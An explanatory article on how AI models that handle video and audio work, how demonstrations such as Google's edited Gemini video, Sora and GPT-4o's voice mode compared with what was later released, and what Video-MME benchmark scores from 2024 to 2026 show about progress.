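# Progress of AI models that process video and audio, and why it has lagged public expectations

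## What video and audio models are

Video and audio models are AI systems that take in or produce moving pictures or sound. Some answer questions about recordings, while others transcribe speech, hold spoken conversations, or generate video with a matching soundtrack. Most of the question-answering systems grew out of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and share much of their design. Demonstrations in 2023 and 2024 led many people to expect that models would soon handle video and sound as well as they handled text. Progress since then has been fast on some tasks and slow on others, and whether it has been disappointing depends on how it is measured.

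Researchers call each kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video, a modality. In practice, video combines several modalities. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a sequence of still pictures, or frames, with a sound signal and sometimes aligned text such as subtitles. The frame rate is the number of frames per second (fps) that a camera records or a model receives. A phone usually records at about 30 fps, while many tests give the model 1 fps.

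### Tokens, attention and training

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a piece of a word in text, a small patch in a picture, or a short slice of sound in a recording. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks one, appends it and repeats. If x is the recording and the question, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x), each of which is the probability of one token given x and the answer tokens before it.

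Nearly all these models are transformers, neural networks made of many stacked layers. Every token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer revises mainly through attention. For each token, the layer computes how relevant every earlier token is, then adds in a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q contains a search vector for each token, K a vector to match against it, and V the content to pass on. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each search vector, keeps the match scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. For example, the vector for the word "broke" in a question can take in information from the patches of a frame that show shards.

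The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Qwen3.5-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a context window of 256,000 tokens. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), that is enough for more than 10 hours of sound but only about 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second. For longer recordings, some developers use agentic video understanding, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to load them as pictures, sound or a transcript.

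Video and audio models need encoders to turn pixels and sound waves into vectors for a language model. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A vision encoder cuts each picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. An audio encoder does the same to a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of each pitch over time. A small trained network, the adapter, then converts both sets of vectors into the form the language model uses for words.

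Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these computations. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous dataset, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The Qwen Team used both plain text and text paired with images, video and sound, including more than 100 million hours of audio-visual recordings.

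Post-training then trains the model to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on example questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a rule or another model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In group relative policy optimization, a common version that Meng and colleagues describe, an answer's score counts only relative to the others in its group.

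### One clip, two designs

In a 20-second clip, someone crosses a kitchen with a glass, drops it, and after a moment says "oh, great" in a flat, annoyed voice, while a radio plays in the next room. A model that processes video and audio might be asked what broke and what the person said.

A cascade is a chain of separate models that pass text to one another. ChatGPT's original voice mode was a cascade of three models, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). A simple model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another simple model converted the reply to speech. To handle the clip, a cascade also needs a model that describes pictures. The speech recogniser returns "oh, great". The captioning model, given a handful of frames, returns something like "a person in a kitchen, broken glass on the floor". The text model receives these two lines with the question and correctly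 answers that a glass broke and that the person said "oh, great".

The transcript makes the person sound pleased, because the speech recogniser writes down only words and drops the tone of voice, along with the crash and the radio. Later links in the chain can't recover what an earlier one dropped. Unless the designers attached times to both lines, the text model also can't tell whether the remark came before or after the fall. Researchers call the task of saying when something happens in a recording temporal grounding. OpenAI listed tone, multiple speakers and background noise among the losses in its own chain. That chain was also slow, with average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, compared with about a third of a second for GPT-4o, which replaced it.

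GPT-4o was a native multimodal model, one that takes in pictures or sound without first converting them to text. A native model that takes text, images, audio and video together is called omni-modal. One example is Qwen3.5-Omni, and the Qwen Team has published how it processes a clip. The system computes a spectrogram with 128 pitch bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds. Its audio encoder compresses this to one token per 160 milliseconds, so the 20-second clip yields 125 sound tokens. The vision encoder turns a selection of frames into picture tokens. The system then arranges both streams by time and writes the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each stretch of video. The falling glass, the crash and the voice therefore sit close together in one sequence, in the order they happened. A component called the Thinker writes the answer as text, and another called the Talker produces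 the speech.

*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens inside a small predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni. The test questions resemble the one about the glass. For example, one asks what a man in a blue shirt says right before he puts on a red jacket. The researchers blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. In the early and middle layers, frames exchanged information with one another and, where the question needed both, with the sound. The middle layers moved the result into the question's tokens, and the late layers moved it from there to the answer. Blocking the direct route from pictures and sound to the answer made almost no difference. The traces cover only questions that the model answered correctly.

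A model given a video's sound does not necessarily use it. Selvakumar and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of short clips with unrelated ones and asked the same small model to describe the visuals and the sound. It scored 23 percent on describing the sound, compared with 60 percent when the clips had their own soundtracks, and it often reported noises that the visible objects might have made. Such a model tends to miss events that can be heard but not seen, such as a glass breaking outside the frame.

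A cascade doesn't always lose information that matters. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) proposes that a native speech model should behave like a cascade when the transcript carries nearly all the information in the recording about the right answer. To test this, Billa built cascades around the same language models that several native models use. When sorting news items by topic, the native model Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost completely, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Detecting sarcasm in television dialogue depends more on tone, and on that task Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68 percent, against 60 percent for the strongest cascade. The smaller open models had little or no advantage over cascades. Similarly, in the 2025 test *WildSpeech-Bench*, a simple cascade fell clearly behind only on questions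 that depend on stress and tone. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may make better use of the speaker's voice.

Designers also mix the two approaches. *FireRedChat* (2025), a voice system, has a "semi-cascaded" version in which one model takes in speech directly and writes text, and a separate synthesiser reads the text out. OpenAI's GPT-Live is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, but it hands questions that need deeper reasoning to a separate model such as GPT-5.5 (Uberti and Malkani, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, 2026).

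### Understanding and generation

Understanding tasks take video or audio as input and produce text, such as an answer to a question about a clip. Generation tasks produce video or audio, often from a written description. A voice assistant does some of both. Qwen3.5-Omni can speak its answers but cannot produce video.

Separate models, built by different methods, have mostly handled understanding and generation. According to *UniGRPO* (2026), a paper on combining the two for still images, next-token prediction came to dominate understanding while diffusion models dominated image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture, video or sound remains. The split is partly due to what each task requires. A model can tell that a glass broke from the gist of a few frames, but to generate the scene it has to determine the shape of every shard and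 keep it the same from one frame to the next. *What Generation Knows* (2026) says that understanding relies on broad meaning and generation on fine visual detail, so many combined models keep a separate encoder for each.

Combined systems for video exist. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) sorts them by how much the two halves share. In some, they share a single sequence of tokens, while in others they share only a task that a controlling agent passes between specialised tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* creates video from any kind of input. Its version 1.2 Flash, introduced in November in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Google DeepMind still lists a specialised video generator, Veo, alongside Gemini Omni.

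*Video Understanding* (2026) points out that combining generation and understanding in one model is harder for video than for still images, because video covers longer stretches of time, requires stricter consistency and takes far more computation. *What Generation Knows* reports that skill at generating has so far carried over only weakly to understanding, so a model that produces a convincing video of a breaking glass may still fail to answer a simple question about such a video.

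### How a multiple-choice benchmark works

Most measurements of video understanding come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of the newest, *Video-MME-v2* (Video-MME Team, 2026), contains 800 videos, with four questions about each and eight possible answers per question. The model receives the video, the question and the options, and replies with a letter, which a program compares with the correct one. At least one wrong option has to fit part of the evidence but contradict a key detail. For the kitchen clip, that option might be something the person did say, but before the glass fell.

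The chance level and the human baseline help readers interpret a score. The chance level is what blind guessing would earn, which on this test is one in eight, or 12.5 percent. The human baseline is what people earn, which is 94.9 percent. It comes from reviewers who also helped check the questions, so it describes careful experts more than casual viewers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the team's first round of tests, scored 66.1 percent with sound and 56.8 percent without it.

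A score above chance does not prove that a model used the video. Asked "what broke?", anyone might reasonably guess "a glass". Researchers call this the language prior, meaning what a model can guess from the wording of a question and general knowledge, without watching or listening. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, measured it by withholding the video. On Video-MME-v2, a newer Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 68.2 percent with the video and 26.7 percent without it, so about a quarter of its margin over chance required no video. The Video-MME Team had already removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone. A score without the video is a fairer baseline than chance, although it does not show whether the correct answers came from general knowledge, badly written options or test questions that leaked into the training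 data.

Video-MME-v2 also has a non-linear score, which rewards answering several related questions about one video correctly. In groups that test a single skill, a model with N correct answers out of four earns (N/4)², so two correct answers earn 25 percent of the credit instead of 50. In groups that form a chain of reasoning, only the correct answers before the first mistake count. By this measure, the experts scored 90.7 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4. The gap is wider than in plain accuracy, partly because inconsistent answers lose more credit and partly because squaring lowers a middling score more than a high one.

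### Three meanings of "lag"

The claim that video and audio models have lagged can mean that they are behind what was promised, behind text models, or behind human ability, and each comparison needs different evidence.

An ability is "behind promises" if it arrived later, or in a weaker form, than its maker announced or its demonstration suggested. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that an early version of its new voice mode would reach paying users "in the coming weeks". One can compare the timing and features promised in such a statement with the eventual release.

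"Behind text models" means that video or audio abilities improved more slowly than text abilities over the same period, or that a model does worse when it receives the same question as audio. The paper *AzeroS* (2026) provides an unusually clean comparison of the second kind. On VoiceBench, a test for voice assistants, a text model from the Qwen2.5 family scored 77.5 when it received the questions as text. With audio questions, a cascade scored 76.1 and a native speech model from the same family scored 72.9. Comparisons of progress over time are rougher because video and text benchmarks contain different questions, so a ten-point gain may not represent the same amount of improvement on both.

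A model is behind people when it scores below a human baseline. On Video-MME-v2, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy is 29 points lower than that of human experts. A product can do everything its maker announced and still be that far behind people, and a model can gain on people every year while falling further behind text models.

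## What the public was led to expect, and what it got

Much of the excitement about video and voice AI goes back to three demonstrations: a Google video in December 2023, the first clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora in February 2024, and OpenAI's live presentation of GPT-4o in May 2024. The public got a version of each between four months and a year later. Some versions came close to the demonstration, while others had a narrower range of abilities. OpenAI has since closed Sora.

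### Google's Gemini video, December 2023

Google published "Hands on with Gemini" on December 6, 2023, to show off its new family of models. In the video, a person draws, shuffles cups and holds up objects while talking, and a voice answers almost at once, as though it were watching and listening. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that the video had 1.6 million views on YouTube. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes the video's footnote: "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity".

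Google confirmed to the BBC that its team had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The model had received no video or audio. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post Google published at the same time as the video, also described the method, but a viewer who read only the footnote would not have known it.

In one scene, Gemini seems to follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. According to Chen, the team first explained the three positions and gave the model two worked examples. Each example paired pictures of a swap with the numbers of the swapped cups and a line giving the result, such as "ball, empty, empty." Shown pictures of a new swap, Gemini correctly named the cups and the ball's final position. Chen added that it did not always succeed, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. The test was much easier than the scene suggested, because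 the team had already picked out the moments that mattered and given the model a notation for recording them. A model watching real footage has to find the swaps in a continuous stream and keep track of the ball without help.

The BBC found similar differences in other scenes. In the video, the person squeezes a rubber duck and mentions the squeak, and Gemini then recognises the material. In the actual test, the team showed Gemini a still picture of the duck and typed that it squeaked when squeezed. Gemini also appears to invent a geography game when it sees a map, but the real prompt gave it the rules and examples of a correct and an incorrect answer.

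A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president then in charge of its chatbot Bard, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, Fortune). That fairly described the individual answers, but not the live conversation that viewers thought they were seeing. The public also couldn't yet use Gemini Ultra, the strongest version, which Google planned to release the following year. Bard ran on Gemini Pro, which Robison compared to the older GPT-3.5.

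Google's written promise was modest. Chen said that people would soon be able to try prompts of this kind, made of pictures and text, in a free web tool for developers. The video led people to expect much more, an assistant that could see and hear in real time, and Google gave no date for it. Four months after the video, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* (2024) judged that this was "still nowhere close to reality". Google did demonstrate live streaming of sound and video with a later model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on December 11, 2024. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who wrote about it that week, was impressed (Willison, 2024). The working version therefore came about a year after the staged one.

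### Sora, from first clips to closure

OpenAI announced Sora in mid-February 2024 with videos of up to a minute made from written descriptions. Objects and scenery stayed unusually stable as the camera moved. Most people judged the model by clips that OpenAI had chosen. Only a select group could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stunning video generation debut Sora feels like a GPT-4 moment*.

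OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got the physics of many basic interactions wrong, including breaking glass, The Decoder reported. Food did not always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. But OpenAI also suggested that larger models could overcome these problems, and called scaling a promising path to "general purpose simulators of the physical world". That goal was far more ambitious than making attractive clips, and OpenAI gave no date for reaching it.

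OpenAI released Sora to the public in the second week of December 2024, ten months after the preview, as an updated model called Sora Turbo. OpenAI's *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024), a newsletter for educators, listed it among that week's releases. It had a mixed reception, VentureBeat later wrote, and by then many competitors offered their own video generators.

Sora later became a stand-alone app with a social network for sharing AI videos, and it was popular at first. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing 100,000 downloads on the first day, although users needed an invitation, and later more than a million, a mark it reportedly reached faster than ChatGPT had. But new downloads fell by 32 percent from November to December 2025, a time of year when most apps do well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting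 down its Sora video generation app* (2026). By January the app had dropped out of the top 100 in the US iPhone store.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The website and app stopped working on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the end date for the API, the interface that let other companies' software use the model. PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch* reported that the closure also ended a licensing arrangement with Disney, and that OpenAI would use its video techniques to train robots.

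The closure is weak evidence about the quality of AI video. OpenAI was still improving the product in its final weeks. According to TechInformed (2026), which cites OpenAI's list of changes, the company gave developers longer clips and sharper pictures on March 12 and added an editor to the app on March 19, five days before the announcement. Falling use and a change of priorities are better explanations. Neowin described the decision as part of a shift towards AI for coding. Google kept its own video generators going, and its July 2026 model list for developers describes Veo 3.1 as producing video with synchronised sound.

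### GPT-4o's voice and camera, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o live on May 13, 2024, and said in its announcement that the accompanying videos ran at normal speed. Viewers could see the faults as well as the strengths. According to Fortune (2024), the sound often cut out while the researchers were speaking. After coaching one of them through an algebra problem, the model said in a flirtatious-sounding voice, "that's quite the outfit you've got on."

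OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o accepted any combination of text, audio, images and video, and could produce any combination of text, audio and images. The company also talked about ChatGPT learning to watch a game and explain what was happening. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted a single word, "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with a talking operating system.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released only GPT-4o's text and image input and its text output. This caused some confusion, because paying customers could select GPT-4o in ChatGPT and might reasonably have thought they were using what they had seen on stage. Two days later, Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in "4o" mode is not running the new features yet* that the new voice and image output were missing.

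OpenAI had planned to release the voice mode to a small group of paying users in late June. It then said, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that it needed another month, in part to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". The wider rollout came in September, about four months after the demonstration. Camera and screen sharing came on December 12, seven months after the demonstration, for subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Teams plans. VentureBeat reported that business and education customers would have to wait until January, and that people in the European Union, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein could not use the new voice mode.

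How late this was depends on the feature. OpenAI had promised an early version of the voice mode "in the coming weeks", and it missed its late-June target. In the same announcement, it said it would work on the remaining kinds of input and output over the "upcoming weeks and months", and seven months arguably fits that description. OpenAI promised developers less from the start. Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) reported that OpenAI would first offer the audio and video features to "a small group of trusted partners".

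When the camera mode arrived, at least one experienced user, Willison, thought it lived up to the demonstration. He pointed a phone at some chickens, told ChatGPT their names, and found that it could identify each bird later in the conversation. This was only one informal trial on an easy subject, but it was a real conversation about live video. Google's 2023 video had only appeared to show one.

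### Whose expectations are on record

There is little evidence of what the general public expected. View counts and downloads show that people were curious, but not what they thought the systems could do or how soon they hoped to use them. Most of the documented expectations come from AI companies, technology reporters and well-known people on the internet.

Many of those people were amazed. AI Business' *OpenAI Debuts 'Insane Quality' Video Generation Model* collected reactions to Sora on the day of its announcement. The podcaster Lex Fridman called it "truly remarkable", and the YouTuber MrBeast told Altman, "plz don't make me homeless." The joke implies that AI video would compete with professional entertainers, but reactions like these can't be scored as forecasts because they don't include a date or a specific kind of work. A survey would be better evidence if it had asked a representative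 sample, before these products came out, when AI would make a full-length film that people would pay to see.

Expectations were not always too high. In January 2024, Google demonstrated Lumiere, which generated five-second clips. A few weeks later, OpenAI's Sora generated clips of up to 60 seconds, and DailyAI's *OpenAI introduces Sora, an advanced text-to-video model* (2024) said that they made Lumiere "look quite quaint". A prediction of the next year of AI video based on Lumiere would probably have been too low. But Sora was then a preview rather than a product, and a minute is still long for a single clip. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, from November 2026, is limited to 15 seconds.

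### What the leading models accept in December 2026

The GPT-4o announcement also encouraged the broader expectation that one model would soon accept every kind of input. Developers' documentation shows that some models still do not. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, accept text and images and produce text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists audio and video as "Not supported". *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, reports the same limits for that model's November 17 successor, based on OpenAI's model page.

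By contrast, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs for that model and for two older ones, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google introduced a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18, and LLMBase's *Google AI Models*, a third-party directory, lists the same four inputs for it, plus files. Google Cloud lists models that generate video separately, in *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* and *Google models*.

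| Model | Accepts | Produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Text, images | Text | TrustList, based on OpenAI's model page |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Text, images | Text | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Text, images | Text | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Text, images, audio, video, files | Text | LLMBase, a third party |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Google Cloud |
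| Qwen3.5-Omni (Alibaba) | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech | Qwen Team's technical report |
| Gemini Omni Flash, first preview (Google) | Text, images, video | Text, video | Google Cloud |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | Text, images | Video with sound | Google Cloud and Google |

OpenAI's flagship officially accepts fewer kinds of input than the company announced for GPT-4o two and a half years earlier. OpenAI has moved speech into separate products, most recently GPT-Live, which came to phones in July 2026 and to the ChatGPT desktop app later that month. ChatGPT users may therefore be able to talk to it even though the company's most capable model does not accept audio.

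Google splits the work among several models too. Its slogan for Gemini Omni is "Create anything from anything", but the documentation for the first preview lists audio as unsupported. Google offers a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Live, for live conversation.

A model does not need to be especially large or advanced to take video as input. Google Cloud describes Gemma 3n, a free model for devices with limited computing power, as accepting text, images, video and audio. The missing inputs in GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 therefore reflect their developers' choices about what to build and offer, rather than a technical limit that only the largest models can overcome. The table lists which inputs each model accepts, but a model can accept a video and still misunderstand it.

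An app can make a text-and-image model appear to accept video. Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra* explains that users of the OpenAI and Anthropic models can extract frames from a recording or make a transcript, and give the model those instead. This is often enough. The slides and words of a recorded lecture, for example, may contain everything needed to answer a question about it.

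It would work less well for the kitchen clip. The moment of impact might fall between two frames, and the crash and the annoyed tone would be lost, as in a cascade, unless someone described them in writing. Google's team did this in 2023 when it typed the rubber duck's squeak into the prompt.

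## How fast scores on video questions have risen

Developers have reported scores on the Video-MME test since 2024, so it gives a fairly continuous record of how well models understand videos. The best reported score rose from 75 percent in May 2024 to 90 percent in July 2026. That comparison overstates the improvement because the 2024 model had only the pictures, while the 2026 model also had subtitles. With matching inputs, the rise is about 9 to 13 points, so the best models still make roughly half as many mistakes as in 2024.

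### Video-MME from 2024 to 2026

*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,700 questions about 900 YouTube videos, on subjects from astronomy to magic shows. The videos last from 11 seconds to an hour and total about 254 hours. Researchers watched each one in full and wrote three questions about it, each with four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. One question requires a date shown on screen, a place named in the narration and some arithmetic.

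The researchers also estimated how much of a video someone has to see to be sure of an answer. For a sample of the videos, annotators marked the smallest set of clips that would prove each answer correct. The median combined length of these clips was 26 seconds for videos under two minutes and almost 15 minutes for videos of half an hour to an hour. To reduce the number of questions that could be answered from text alone, the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions without the videos and revised or removed those it answered correctly. Its accuracy without video then fell below 15 percent, which is worse than guessing, presumably because the filter also caught questions it had answered correctly by luck. The team filtered the questions using only one model from 2024, so later models, which have more knowledge, may be able to answer more of them without the video.

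In the first round of tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0 percent from pictures alone and GPT-4o scored 71.9. The best open model, VILA-1.5, scored 59.0. Adding subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by about 6 points, to 81.3 percent, while adding the original soundtrack raised it by about 4. Its accuracy from pictures alone fell from 81.7 percent on short videos to 67.4 percent on long ones.

Most later results come from the developers' own tables, which do not all use the same inputs. Unusually, the model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from early 2026, lists scores both with and without subtitles. The model card for Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists only scores with subtitles. Results with the soundtrack are rarer. Wizwand's *Text Query QA on VideoMME w/ audio*, a page that collects published results, shows 89 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro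 in April 2026.

| Input | Best in May 2024 | Best later score found | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 75.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 87.7 | 12.7 |
| Pictures and subtitles | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 81.3 | Kimi K3, 90.0 | 8.7 |
| Pictures and soundtrack | Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 79 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89 | about 10 |

Charts of this test can therefore show different scores and still be correct. The research group Epoch AI, for example, uses the score without subtitles as its main figure (Epoch AI's *Video-MME*), while Kimi reports the higher score with subtitles.

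Most of the gain came before 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 88.4 percent with subtitles, 7 points above the 2024 record. Kimi K3 then scored 90.0 percent, only 1.6 points higher. Agarwal and Jain (2026) surveyed four leading models in August for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* and found no higher score.

Small models have improved as well. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports 78.5 percent for an open model with about nine billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the best commercial model tested, scored lower than that without subtitles and higher with them.

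### What saturation means

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. The ceiling may be lower than 100 percent, since some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct. Fu and colleagues' main results include no human score, so they don't show how far above 90 percent scores could still rise.

Kimi's table lists Kimi K3 at 90.0, GPT-5.6 Sol at 89.5 and GPT-5.5 at 89.3. With 2,700 questions and an accuracy of 90 percent, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the order of the three models means very little. Kimi (2026) averaged the scores over three runs, which reduces the effect of chance on the models' answers but not on the selection of questions.

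Differences in test set-up can change scores by more than that. In Qwen's table, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.4 percent without subtitles and 77.6 percent with them. Adding subtitles should not make a model worse at this task, so the drop probably has more to do with how the testers supplied the subtitles or frames than with the model's ability to understand video.

Saturation also makes progress look slower than it is. A model that improves greatly on hard questions can gain only a few points on a test where it already gets nine in ten right. Developers tend to stop reporting scores on such tests. Agarwal and Jain found that developers reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for any of the four leading models in their survey, though both text benchmarks were once standard in announcements. Developers still report Video-MME, but it is now in a similar position. The project page for *Video-MME-v2*,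 by the same team, says that scores were saturating while a clear gap remained between the leaderboard and what users experienced.

### A harder test in April 2026

The replacement was Video-MME-v2, which puts questions in groups of four and gives eight options for each. The videos average 10.4 minutes, and almost all are under 20 minutes, so the added difficulty does not come from length. According to *Video-MME-v2*, 12 annotators and 50 reviewers spent more than 3,300 hours on the benchmark. To reduce the risk that models had seen the material in training, the team took over 80 percent of the videos from 2025 or later and left out well-known films and television programmes.

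The questions fall into three levels. Level 1 questions involve finding and combining information, such as reading a sign, counting objects or matching a sound to a picture. For the kitchen clip, one might be what the person was holding while the radio was playing. Level 2 questions depend on change over time, for example whether "oh, great" came before or after the glass fell. Level 3 questions require reasoning about people, stories or the physical world, for example to judge whether the person was really pleased.

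The table shows results for human experts and for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the first round. All figures except those in the first row are non-linear scores.

| | Experts, with sound | Gemini 3 Pro, with sound | Gemini 3 Pro, pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 94.9 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| Non-linear score | 90.7 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Level 1 | 94.8 | 64.0 | 43.2 |
| Level 2 | 91.1 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
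| Level 3 | 87.9 | 40.6 | 30.2 |

Video-MME-v2 separates models that looked similar on Video-MME. The nine-billion-parameter model in *WeMM-Video* trails Gemini 3 Pro by about 10 points on Video-MME, but it scores 40.6 on Video-MME-v2, about 25 points behind if that figure is plain accuracy. The inputs may not match exactly, but that can't fully explain such a large difference.

The team sees each of the three levels as building on the one before. Since scores with sound fall from level to level, it argues that mistakes in basic perception carry over into judgements about time, and then into reasoning. That is plausible, but these results can't establish it. Each group of four questions belongs to a single category, so a model's Level 1 and Level 3 scores come from different groups and usually different videos. The scores also don't always fall. From pictures alone, Gemini 3 Pro, ByteDance's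 Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all did slightly better at Level 2 than at Level 1.

### Sound, subtitles and thinking

Sound adds 9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Video-MME-v2, whereas subtitles added less than one point on the original test. This is partly because Level 1 of the new test includes questions about what someone said at a certain moment, or what was on screen when a sound occurred, which a model given only pictures has to guess. Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell most at Level 1, by about 21 points, compared with 5 at Level 2.

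The experts always had the sound, so the scores from pictures alone have no human equivalent. Without sound, the experts would have missed some of the same questions. The fair comparison is therefore the 29-point gap between their 94.9 and the 66.1 scored with sound, rather than the 38-point gap between their 94.9 and the 56.8 scored from pictures alone.

The team gave raw sound to omni-modal models and written subtitles or transcripts to the rest. It also varied the number of frames, partly because of technical limits. Gemini 3 Pro received one frame per second, compressed to fit a size limit, while GPT-5 received 50 frames for the whole video. Using more frames raised the non-linear score of Qwen3.5-397B, the best open model, from 30.6 with 64 frames to 39.1 with up to 512. GPT-5's score of 37.0 may therefore reflect the 50-frame limit as much as the model's ability.

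The team also tested "thinking", a mode in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Thinking helped more when subtitles were present. The mid-sized Qwen3.5-122B gained 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. Qwen3-VL-235B gained 1.3 points with subtitles and lost 0.6 without them, but KimiVL, a small model, lost 3.3 points in both cases.

The team concludes from this that models rely too much on language when they reason. For some models, the raw gains overstate the case. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-122B scored 20.9 with subtitles and 12.5 without them, and thinking improved those scores by 28 and 30 percent respectively. Better evidence comes from the models whose scores fell with thinking when they had no subtitles. A model that misreads a frame can base several steps of reasoning on the mistake, and subtitles make this less likely. But subtitles also contain information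 that the pictures lack, so even a model that reasons carefully would benefit from them.

### How much the scoring formula explains

Gemini 3 Pro's non-linear score is lower than its accuracy. The team takes this as a sign that even the best models are inconsistent, often answering some questions about a video correctly and missing others. A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that most of the gap comes from the formula for the non-linear score.

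Groups that test one skill earn (N/4)² for N correct answers. Suppose that a model gets each question right with probability p, and that success on one question has no bearing on success on the next. N then has an average of 4p and a variance of 4p(1−p). The average of N² is the variance plus the square of the average, or 4p(1−p) + 16p². Dividing by 16 gives the expected score:

p² + p(1−p)/4

At p = 0.661, the formula gives 0.437 + 0.056, or about 49.3 on the test's scale. Gemini 3 Pro actually scored 50.8 on these groups. The formula also comes close to the actual scores of much stronger and much weaker test-takers.

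| | Accuracy on all questions | Expected score if answers are independent | Actual score on single-skill groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 60.5 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

With 66.1 percent of its answers correct, Gemini 3 Pro could have scored anywhere from 45, if it had got two or three questions right in every group of four, to 66, if it had always got all four right or all four wrong. Its actual score is near the value expected if its answers were independent, and slightly toward the consistent end. The human experts' score is just as close to the value for independent answers, so they differ from the model in making far fewer mistakes rather than in being more consistent.

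The check is approximate because the accuracy figures cover all the questions, including those in the chains of reasoning, and because questions vary in difficulty. The expected score rises if some videos are easier than others, since correct answers then cluster in the same groups, and it falls if the four questions within a group differ in difficulty. These two effects might cancel and hide some real inconsistency. The share of groups in which a model got none, one, two, three or four answers right would be a better test of consistency than any average.

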